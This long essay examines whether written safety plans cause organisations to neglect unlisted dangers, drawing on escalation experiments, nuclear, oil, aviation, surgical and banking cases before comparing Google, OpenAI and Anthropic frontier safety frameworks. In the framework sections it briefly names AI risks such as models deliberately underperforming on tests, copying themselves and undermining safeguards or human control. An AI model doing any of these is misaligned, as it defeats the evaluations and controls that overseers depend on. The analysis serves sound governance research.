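Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, put 240 business students in charge of a fictional company's research budget. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million. The other half learned that a previous manager had made the choice. All the students then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

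| Who made the first choice | Average given to that division after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| A previous manager | $8.4 million | $8.9 million |

Students gave a failing division about $4 million more if they had chosen it themselves than if they had inherited the choice. This wasn't just because they still believed they had picked the better division, since they should then also have favoured it after it succeeded, and they gave it slightly less than half the money. Nor can the division's greater need alone explain the difference, because students who inherited the choice had the same reason to help and didn't give the extra money.

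The effect depends on the setting. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?*, moved the task to decisions about advertising and product design and found little sign of the effect. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Sleesman and colleagues combined more than three decades of research and concluded that personal responsibility increases escalation on average. People also escalated more when failure threatened their self-image, and less when they had information about other uses for the money.

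A related finding held up in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), for which Klein and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 groups. One task asked people to imagine having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. They were slightly keener to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, although going wouldn't recover the money. The difference was less than a third of a standard deviation. A bias of that size would occasionally make a close decision go the wrong way, but it wouldn't make a company keep a test that everyone could see had failed.

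For AI companies, the direction of the bias matters as much as its size. Staw's students had put money into a division, and an AI company's largest investment is in its models. A training run can cost vastly more than the evaluations that follow it, and senior managers are more closely identified with the model than with a bioweapons test. If they escalate, they are therefore more likely to push an expensive model towards release than to defend an outdated safeguard. Escalation of commitment would then produce redefinition under pressure, with lock-in mainly among the smaller group of people whose reputations depend on the framework.

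The experiments can't show how strong either tendency would be with real careers at stake. Studies of bank managers deciding whether to write off loans they approved are more informative about that.

### Remedies that psychologists have tested

A popular remedy for overconfidence in a plan is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The idea draws on *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain past and future events, some described as certain and others as only possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for events they took to be certain. Whether an event was in the past or the future made little difference.

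Mitchell and colleagues measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that imagining a failure makes people 30% better at identifying its true causes, although management writers often cite it as evidence of this. A longer list of possible failures is still useful to an AI company, because somebody can check each one. It also addresses the problem Russo and Kolzow identified, that missing causes don't come to mind.

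In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than students who listed its advantages and drawbacks. That effect would be useful at a company that trusts its framework too much, but at one that already doubts its framework, it could just as easily give managers an excuse to drop a burdensome duty.

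Spelling out what "other" contains can also help. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler showed that people judge an event more probable when a description breaks it into parts, and less probable when it breaks up the alternative instead. A framework that details the steps to a biological weapon and gives everything else a single phrase therefore makes everything else seem less likely. The company could reduce this imbalance by naming half a dozen examples under "other". They should be strong, typical examples, because Sloman and colleagues found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (2004) that weak or unusual ones can lower people's estimates. Naming examples could also make them seem too likely, since Slovic and colleagues note that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence.

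Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of getting people to abandon a losing choice, using a task in which students divided a brewery's marketing budget between two products. Three of them reduced escalation:

- Students set a minimum target beforehand and agreed to reconsider if the product missed it.
- The experimenters made failure less threatening to the students' standing.
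- They told students that they would judge how well they had made the decision, and not how it turned out.

A minimum target closely resembles a capability threshold, since in both cases people decide in advance what result should change their course. The minimum-target finding is therefore some of the better laboratory evidence for the opposite view, that a framework makes a company more responsive to bad news. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, similarly found that people who had set a spending limit often stopped when they reached it, even when carrying on would have been worthwhile. This is also a form of lock-in, but it leads people to stop too early rather than too late.

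Companies could apply the same remedy to the framework itself. Besides writing down which test results would show that a model is dangerous, they could write down which would show that a test is useless. For example, if a company agreed in advance to replace any test on which both its weakest and its strongest models get nearly full marks, nobody would have to admit to a mistake when the test was replaced.

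Judging managers by how they make decisions is harder to recommend, because Power's account of defensive record-keeping suggests that managers who expect to be judged this way will make their decisions look careful in the records. The students in Simonson and Staw's experiment had one short task and little opportunity to learn to do this.

### From short tasks to companies

Higher stakes alone probably won't remove these biases. Slovic and colleagues asked people factual questions and had them state the odds that each answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability helped somewhat, but people were still too certain. Most were eager to bet money on their odds when asked, and they lost heavily. Professionals did no better in one small test, in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment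 could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the right answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

Working in groups doesn't reliably prevent escalation either. In *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) gave a version of Staw's task to both individuals and groups, and groups that were responsible for the first choice escalated too.

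Groups should have a bigger advantage when they are searching. If 66% of radiologists miss a breast mass while looking for lung nodules, and each misses it independently, the chance that eight radiologists all miss it is about 4%. But a single radiologist with a broader task did about as well, missing it about 3% of the time. Colleagues at an AI company are also far from independent, since they run the same tests and attend the same meetings. An outsider who has never read the framework may add more than another tester who knows it well.

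Time is the biggest difference between a laboratory and a company. The students with the short fault tree couldn't spend a week on the problem, take an engine apart or ask a friend. Safety staff can do the equivalent, and they wrote their list themselves, so they may remember what they left out and why. The neglect of unlisted dangers is therefore probably much less severe at a careful company than the 1978 figures suggest. But over months of work, people can also become attached to a plan and used to its gaps, which a one-hour experiment can't measure.

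Companies also get feedback that the participants never had. The students never saw a car fail to start because of a fault they had overlooked. When an AI company overlooks a danger, users, outside researchers or attackers may find it within weeks of a release. The company's reaction then depends on who receives the report and whether they have the authority to act on it, which none of these experiments tested.

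## Evidence from nuclear power, oil, aviation, medicine and banking

Before the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, engineers had reported to their managers the weaknesses that later ruined the reactors. Official inquiries worked out who received those reports and why they led to so little action, questions the laboratory experiments couldn't answer. Unlike the inquiries, studies of pilots, surgeons and bankers include many ordinary days on which nothing went badly wrong.

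### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room had gone out, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light only showed whether the valve was receiving a signal to open.

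Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. They had been trained not to let it fill up, so they cut the flow from the pumps. The level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank, so the core was losing its cooling water. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

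President Carter asked a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), traced part of the confusion to how engineers and regulators thought about safety. They had studied the worst equipment failures they could identify, such as a sudden break in a large cooling-water pipe. Such breaks were central to the plant's design basis, the set of accidents that regulators require a plant to withstand. The commission found that people had become preoccupied with large breaks and had come to believe that a plant that could control the largest accidents needed little analysis of smaller ones.

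This belief was nearly right about the machinery. Pumps that can keep up with a broken main pipe can easily keep up with a stuck valve, and the commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps running. But a large break develops so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, whereas a small leak can continue for hours, during which operators may misunderstand it. The operators had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the combination they faced that morning, a rising water level in the pressuriser and falling pressure in the reactor. Small leaks were also much more likely than large ones, as a government-sponsored reactor safety study had found in 1975.

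The regulator's labels made the neglect worse because inspectors concentrated on equipment classed as "safety-related". The regulator left the relief valve out of this class because operators could close a second valve behind it, and left out the second valve because the relief valve was in front of it. The commission thought these categories had led the regulator to miss important problems. It also thought companies put so much effort into complying with a huge body of rules that they came to equate compliance with safety, much as Power would later describe.

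Clear warnings preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at reactors built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In one case, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, the operators also cut back the emergency pumps because of a misleading water level. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they discovered the leak after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, and proposed new instructions for operators. Another department raised a technical question about the instructions, nobody settled it, and the operators at Three Mile Island never received the instructions.

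Of the historical cases, this is the clearest evidence that a list can cause neglect, because the commission showed how the preoccupation with large breaks affected training and analysis. Dunn's warning is weaker evidence, because it got stuck between departments, which can happen in an organisation with no plan. Nobody rejected it on the grounds that small leaks were unimportant. The commission also blamed a badly designed control room, where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and a conviction that nuclear plants were safe, which had grown over years without harm to the public.

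### The height of the tsunami at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966. It designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest level on record at the nearby port of Onahama, set by the 1960 tsunami from Chile. TEPCO cut the site, a bluff about 35 metres high, down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, which put them on firmer ground and made it cheaper to pump up seawater for cooling. It placed the seawater pumps at 4 metres.

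Over the next four decades, TEPCO's engineers recalculated the height several times.

| Year | Tsunami height at the site | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Highest level on record at Onahama | Put pumps at 4 m and reactor buildings at 10 m |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Made small changes, such as raising some pump motors |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | A great earthquake in the sea trench off Fukushima | Asked the society for more research |
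| 2008 | About 9 m | A model of a tsunami that struck in the year 869 | Asked the society for more research |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The society's method, with new seabed and tide data | Made small changes to the pumps |

The figure of 15.7 metres was based on a forecast that a government research body published in 2002. Its seismologists thought that an earthquake like the one that caused a devastating tsunami further north in 1896 could happen anywhere along the trench, and they put the chance of one somewhere along it within 30 years at about 20%. In June 2008, TEPCO's engineers presented their calculation to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. In July, Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question before TEPCO built any new defences. TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7 metres on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the area around the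 first four reactors to between 11.5 and 15.5 metres above sea level. It knocked out nearly all their backup power, and three reactors melted down.

NAIIC, the first independent commission chartered by Japan's parliament, investigated why nobody had acted sooner and found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all electricity. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly man-made disaster" (International Business Times, *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*). The commission also criticized the society's method, which electric power companies had helped to develop and which the regulator accepted without examining it properly.

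TEPCO had several reasons to wait. No written record described a tsunami of that size on that stretch of coast, and a sea wall would have taken years and cost tens of billions of yen. In October 2012, TEPCO's own reform task force admitted that staff had also worried that new protection against severe accidents would alarm local people, strengthen lawsuits and perhaps force the company to shut the plant until the work was complete. Anthropic had a similar incentive under its old policy not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the policy's rules made it burdensome to acknowledge the danger.

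Regulators made it easier to delay. In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants didn't need to prepare for a long loss of all power and, according to NAIIC, asked the power companies to write the justification.

TEPCO revised the official height in 2002 and again in 2009, but both revisions used the society's method and required only small changes. The evidence that would have required a sea wall went to a committee for further study, so the number of revisions made TEPCO look more responsive than it was. An AI company could do the same if it often adjusted the details of a test but kept putting off the question of whether it was the right test.

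It's less certain that the warning was clear enough at the time. Judges in Japan's criminal courts doubted that the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to oblige TEPCO's former executives to stop the plant. The executives were acquitted, and the Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in 2025. But in a shareholders' lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ruled in 2022 that four of them could have prevented the accident, and ordered them to pay more than 13 trillion yen. A higher court overturned that ruling in 2025. Muto's request for more research may therefore have been a sincere response to weak evidence. Still, TEPCO could have waterproofed its backup generators while the society did the research, which would have been much cheaper than building a sea wall.

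The operators of two other plants on the same coast prepared better under the same national rules. Tohoku Electric built its Onagawa plant at nearly 15 metres, although it had originally estimated a tsunami of only about 3 metres, and the plant survived waves of about 13 metres. At Tokai, further south, the operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the prefecture published a higher estimate in 2007. The tsunami rose above the height of the old wall but not the new one, and two of the three backup generators kept working. Companies can evidently do more than an official figure requires, and much depends on whether managers treat it as a minimum.

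### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven crew members in April 2010 (Graham and Reilly, 2011). The regulator had approved BP's response plan, which ran to more than 500 pages. The plan listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live in the Gulf of Mexico, and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as a wildlife expert. BP also assured readers that it could respond effectively even to a worst-case spill, with enough people and equipment arriving within hours (quoted by PEER, a campaign group for public employees).

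BP's plan listed a blowout and assumed that an exploratory well could release as much as 250,000 barrels a day. The well that blew out released about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, or about 56,000 a day, less than a quarter of that worst case. Even so, skimming vessels recovered only about 3% of the oil. Several other oil companies had nearly identical plans, some of which mentioned walruses, which don't live in the Gulf of Mexico. These plans were fantasy documents in Clarke's sense, and they show that listing a danger does little good when nobody has tested the safeguard.

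The history of oil spills also fits the idea that people can look harder at a listed danger while neglecting others. Terry Garcia, a member of the commission, told National Geographic (2011) that the industry made serious and successful efforts to improve tanker safety after the Exxon Valdez spill. But industry and government had failed to anticipate new risks, he said, "like an army always preparing for the last war", and their ability to cap a deepwater well remained primitive. A shortage of staff would explain some of this without lock-in. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*, the government had only 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf.

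### Pilots who carry on with a landing

Pilots sometimes continue a landing approach after conditions have become too dangerous. *Cognitive and Contextual Factors in Aviation Accidents* (2001), by Judith Orasanu, Lynne Martin and Jeannie Davison, psychologists working at NASA, reviews major US airline accidents in which investigators had found crew errors. The most common decision error was continuing with the original plan despite signs that it was no longer safe. These signs were often ambiguous and built up gradually, so crews had no clear point at which to reconsider.

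Key Dismukes, Benjamin Berman and Loukia Loukopoulos re-examined 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), and saw this tendency in at least nine of them. In one, in June 1999, the crew of American Airlines flight 1420 hurried to land at Little Rock, Arkansas, before a thunderstorm reached the airport. The controller reported stronger winds and poorer visibility as they approached, but they continued. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and eleven people died. Dismukes and colleagues argue that other skilled crews could easily have done the same, because an accident crew usually behaves much as other crews do.

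Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tracked ordinary flights near Dallas/Fort Worth airport in the 1990s and found that crews flew through the storm in about two-thirds of encounters with storm cells. Airlines also have a written if-then rule for landing. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned below a certain height, the crew must abandon the approach and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies air safety, found that crews who break these limits land anyway about 97% of the time. Nearly all of them land safely, and each safe landing makes the rule seem less important, as in Vaughan's account of normalised deviance.

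These crews couldn't give up their plan to land, although the written rule was meant to make them do so. At an AI company, the corresponding plan is a scheduled release, and the rule that should interrupt it is a capability threshold. The cockpit research therefore provides little evidence against written frameworks. If anything, it suggests that a threshold may be too weak to stop a release that staff have worked towards for months, particularly when earlier close calls ended well.

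### Checklists in operating theatres

The best-known evidence that a short written list can save lives comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams confirmed the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) did not find the same benefit across the whole province.

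| | Eight hospitals, Haynes and colleagues | Ontario, Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Outpatient surgery | About 10% | About 61% |
| Use of the checklist | Patients who received all six measured safety steps rose from 34% to 57% | Nearly all large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance |

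The odds of death fell by almost half in the first study's eight hospitals. The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a benefit of that size. Its margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Many experts think Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without really using the list. The province made hospitals publish their compliance from July 2010, which gave them a reason to report high numbers. The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted those numbers in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The last row of the table supports his doubt, since patients benefited where measured adherence was far from perfect but not where reported compliance was almost complete.

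The way hospitals introduced the list also differed. Haynes and colleagues had a local leader at every hospital, secured the administration's support, showed staff where their current practice fell short and visited each site. They expected changes in culture to account for part of the effect, and Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a continuing debate over whether the culture or the list produced the benefit. According to Urbach and colleagues, only studies that included team training or a wider safety programme had matched the original benefit. But 97 of their 101 hospitals also had some kind of educational programme, so the mere presence of training can't explain the difference. Hospitals that adopted the list early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than late adopters.

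The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It compared patients before and after the change, with no control group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because most of them went home the same day. But a randomised trial suggests that the benefit was probably real. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

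These studies help answer the question of neglect mainly because researchers counted a broad range of serious complications, including some that no item on the checklist addresses. If the checklist had drawn attention away from other dangers, the complications it doesn't cover could have increased while those it covers fell. Total complications fell by about a third in the eight hospitals and barely changed in Ontario. Neither result suggests that listing some hazards did more harm than good. However, the checklist takes a few minutes, while an AI company's evaluations can occupy whole teams for weeks, leaving much less time for anything else.

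### Bad loans and new managers

Staw's theory of escalation can be tested in banks, where careers are at stake and a manager who approved a loan may be reluctant to admit that the borrower won't repay it. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior executives left, banks set aside more money for expected losses and wrote off more bad loans. Losses and write-offs did not predict which executives would leave, so it's unlikely that banks were simply dismissing managers for bad loans already on the books.

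An organisation may not abandon a failing plan until its staff change. But new bank managers may also report losses early because they can blame their predecessors, or act cautiously because they don't yet understand the bank's risks. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) separated these explanations by studying 79 changes of chief executive at Indian government-owned banks, where chief executives must retire at a fixed age however well the bank is doing. The new chief executives raised provisions for bad loans by 8.5% in their first quarter, and the extra provisions did reflect loans that later went bad. But they also cut lending by about 7%, and share prices fell when they announced their first results. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chief executives were mainly protecting themselves. An AI company that puts a new manager in charge of its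 safety framework could likewise get a more honest view of a failing test, along with some needless caution.

The prospect of being replaced may be enough to make a loan officer's ratings more accurate. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examined a multinational bank in Argentina that usually moved each loan officer to new borrowers after three years. Officers rated each borrower's risk from 1, the safest, to 5. By the end of an officer's second year with a borrower, ratings had become so optimistic that borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after controlling for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a successor might soon inspect the file, borrowers rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Ratings became more accurate even for borrowers who then stayed with the same officer.

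These officers apparently knew the bad news and hid it. An officer who downgraded a borrower late in the relationship lost about 15% of the firms they managed, and the loss was two to four times greater if a successor exposed the problem. Staw had self-justification in mind rather than concealment, but the remedy may be similar. If the people who wrote a safety evaluation knew that someone else would take it over on a fixed date, they would have more reason to report its faults before then.

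### What accident inquiries leave out

Someone who read only inquiry reports would conclude that plans nearly always fail, because investigators study accidents, and a serious accident nearly always means that a plan failed somewhere. When a plan works, there is usually no accident to investigate. Onagawa is an exception because researchers could compare it with the Fukushima disaster down the coast.

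Inquiries also make warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose 100 plants each ignore a warning about a flood that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Over 30 years, about three will flood. Investigators will find an ignored warning at all three, and nobody will look through the files of the other 97. Ignoring such a warning may still be reckless, given the harm a meltdown does, but that depends on the size of the risk and the price of protection, so the warning alone doesn't prove it. Investigators also know the outcome, and Fischhoff found in experiments that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

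The studies of routine flights, whole hospital systems and ordinary loans avoid most of this problem, so they are better evidence than the disasters of how often plans help or harm. The disaster inquiries are better at showing how harm happens, because investigators could question witnesses and read internal memos.

### When written plans helped and when they harmed

Written plans worked better under the following conditions, and did harm or failed to help where they were missing.

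- **Managers treated the plan as a minimum.** Tohoku Electric built far above its own estimate, while TEPCO built close to the official figure.
- **The list made people think beyond it.** The surgical checklist has surgeons review "critical and unexpected steps" with the team. At Three Mile Island, the safety labels encouraged inspectors to overlook whatever lacked one.
- **Staff had tested the response.** BP had a plan for a huge blowout but no proven way to stop one in deep water.
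- **People could act before they knew the cause.** After Three Mile Island, US regulators had plants rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure, so that operators could protect the core without first working out which accident they were in.
- **Someone with no stake in the plan could judge the evidence against it.** In the banks, new managers and the prospect of a successor brought bad news out sooner.
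- **Admitting a fault wasn't ruinous.** TEPCO's staff feared that better protection would lead to a shutdown.

The evidence for an independent judge is the strongest because it comes from many banks and from a rotation rule unrelated to borrowers' performance. The contrast between managers who treated a plan as a minimum and those who didn't is based on only a few plants.

Procedures based on symptoms would be hard to copy at an AI company. Nuclear engineers know what pressure a healthy reactor should have, but nobody has an equally clear idea of how a new model should normally behave. A company could still require staff to stop a test whenever a model enters a system it wasn't supposed to reach, even if nobody yet knows which listed danger, if any, the breach falls under.

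## What the frameworks say about risks they do not list

A week before a release, an AI company's testers may notice that a model behaves in a worrying way unrelated to the dangers listed in the company's safety framework. Under Google's written rule, the model's risk would still count as acceptable. OpenAI would use five criteria to decide whether to track the danger. Anthropic would have to explain how it chooses which dangers to assess in its next Risk Report, its regular public assessment of the risks from its models, but it might not have to assess this one.

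### Four documents with different lists

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI has two frameworks. The second version of its voluntary Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, dates from May 2026.

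| Danger | Google | OpenAI (voluntary) | OpenAI (legal) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold | Under research | Listed, but threat models still in development | None |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | None |
| Manipulation of people | Exploratory threshold | None | Listed, but no threshold | None |
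| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, under loss of control | Threshold |
| AI that undermines human control | Threshold | Under research | Exploratory thresholds | Threshold |

These companies build similar technology and read the same research, yet they disagree about which risks to list. Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, for example, while OpenAI (2026) announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the highest of its cyber thresholds. Anthropic may still address cyberattacks elsewhere, since it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety. A company can easily find possible gaps in its own list by comparing it with the others, but it won't find a danger that all of them have missed.

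### Google's default rule

Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which test specific scenarios that staff have worked out for the listed dangers. A model that reaches none of the thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because Google reasons that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

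Lacking the listed abilities makes a model safe only if every route to serious harm requires at least one of them. If a model can cause serious harm by another route, staff who approve any model that lacks those abilities will approve it without having looked for the danger. US nuclear inspectors relied on the "safety-related" label in much the same way before Three Mile Island.

Google says it considers a wide range of risks, drawing on its own lists of possible harms, its staff's expertise and outside research, and that it continues to assess whether other areas could produce serious harm. It also has other safety practices for risks outside the framework, so people at Google may still be able to object to a release even if it is "acceptable" under the framework.

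The promise to search for new dangers is much vaguer than the instructions for testing. Google specifies when staff must test a model against the thresholds and what they must do if it gets close to one, but not who looks for new dangers, how often, or what they must produce. If Ocasio is right that people attend to what their meetings and job descriptions direct them to, the tests will usually take priority over the search.

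Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Reviewers may add new dangers, and can draw on evaluation results, outside research and information from other companies. But evaluations designed for the listed scenarios will seldom reveal anything about an unlisted one. Monitoring after release has a similar limit, because Google emphasises learning from incidents related to the listed dangers.

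In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to its page about the framework. These are lower thresholds that extend the framework to harm that would be significant but not severe. They should help staff react earlier to weapons risks and to models that might evade oversight, but the framework already listed both risks.

Google could make a small but important change to its default rule by deeming a model acceptable only if it reached no threshold and staff had also recorded an open-ended search for other serious dangers. Staff would then have to look for such dangers, though they might well find none.

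### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a danger if it meets five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's framework. Tracking means that staff measure the relevant ability for each major release and prepare safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm | Strange behaviour that nobody can yet explain |
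| Measurable | Tests of the ability can closely track the potential for harm | Harm that appears only after months of ordinary use |
| Severe | Death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An accident that kills a few hundred people |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, the same people could not cause the harm on that scale or at that cost with tools such as those of 2021 | Existing crimes that AI makes slightly easier |
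| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it | Gradual harm that society could still correct |

OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards cover many smaller harms. The requirement that a harm be new might still admit an old harm that becomes much cheaper to commit, such as fraud at a thousandth of the cost.

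The last criterion is harder to defend because it keeps gradual harms off the list of things OpenAI watches most closely, and a gradual harm can be remedied only if somebody notices it and acts in time. The operators at Three Mile Island had time to act because the leak was slow, but they still lost the reactor.

Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria also keeps the list short. If each criterion independently admitted 70% of the dangers worth worrying about, only 17% would meet all five. The 70% is invented, and the criteria surely overlap, but several reasonable criteria together can exclude many of those dangers.

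Some of the excluded dangers go into what OpenAI calls Research Categories. These are abilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. There are five:

- carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- deliberately underperforming on tests
- surviving and copying itself without help
- undermining safeguards
- helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons

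For some risks that are not on its main list, OpenAI promises to work out how each could cause harm, develop ways to measure it and share summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. A risk that can't yet be measured therefore has a way to join the main list. Google's framework doesn't spell out such a process.

Dangers that could never be severe enough do not qualify for this route, and OpenAI excluded persuasion from the framework entirely. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, but it didn't say which criteria persuasion failed. It still forbids using its products for political manipulation and investigates influence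 operations.

The 2025 version also lacks the standing task that OpenAI gave its preparedness team in 2023, to look for "unknown unknowns". It describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on OpenAI's own research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group can also review a danger urgently if the company's understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes. These provisions would allow a determined employee to raise an unlisted danger, but they don't assign anyone to look for such dangers regularly.

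The rewrite now under way may change this. In August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach, but the changes it described concern monitoring, secure test environments and training models to behave well. It didn't mention adding dangers to the list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is organised by stages in a model's life, from research to public release. Stronger containment could still help with unlisted dangers, because a secure test environment limits what a model can do, including things nobody predicted.

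### Anthropic's reasons for choosing a threat

Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning harms large enough to threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems. It sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and AI that automates research.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that states its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. The report must cover at least the threats listed in the policy. It must also give an overall assessment of risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk, which gives its writers a natural place to discuss a danger that has no threshold. Writing out the criteria several times a year should make a gap in the list easier to notice than an annual review would.

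Anthropic doesn't have to name the risks it considered and rejected. A reader might learn that the company assesses only risks that could lead to a global catastrophe, and still not know whether anyone had considered a particular risk. A list of rejected risks, with a sentence explaining each rejection, would be much more useful to critics.

Outside reviewers could fill this gap, but they are asked to focus mostly on the risks that Anthropic has identified. They assess whether the report contains enough information about those risks, whether its reasoning is sound and how the company could reduce the risks further. They may also publish any other concern, as long as they protect confidential information. A full review is compulsory only if a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company,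 can also request one.

Employees face a similar difficulty. Anthropic has a process for them to report breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, and OpenAI has one for raising concerns about breaches of its framework or how the company carries it out. It's not obvious that either process covers an unlisted danger. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and that promise isn't limited to listed risks. Both companies may have other internal channels, but they could easily let staff report unlisted dangers through the same process as breaches.

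Anthropic says it wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. For less severe harms, it refers readers to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for how people may use its models, and to its research on AI's effects on society.

### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Some people might come to rely so heavily on an attentive chatbot that they see less of their friends and ask it for help in a crisis instead of calling a doctor. This could happen even if nobody intended harm and no single conversation looked alarming.

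Google's threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest to covering users' dependence on a model. It describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. But Google treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses a model to harm others. The threshold might apply if a business deliberately used Google's model to make lonely customers dependent. If the dependence grew out of ordinary conversations, it would not bring the model to any threshold, and would be acceptable under the default rule.

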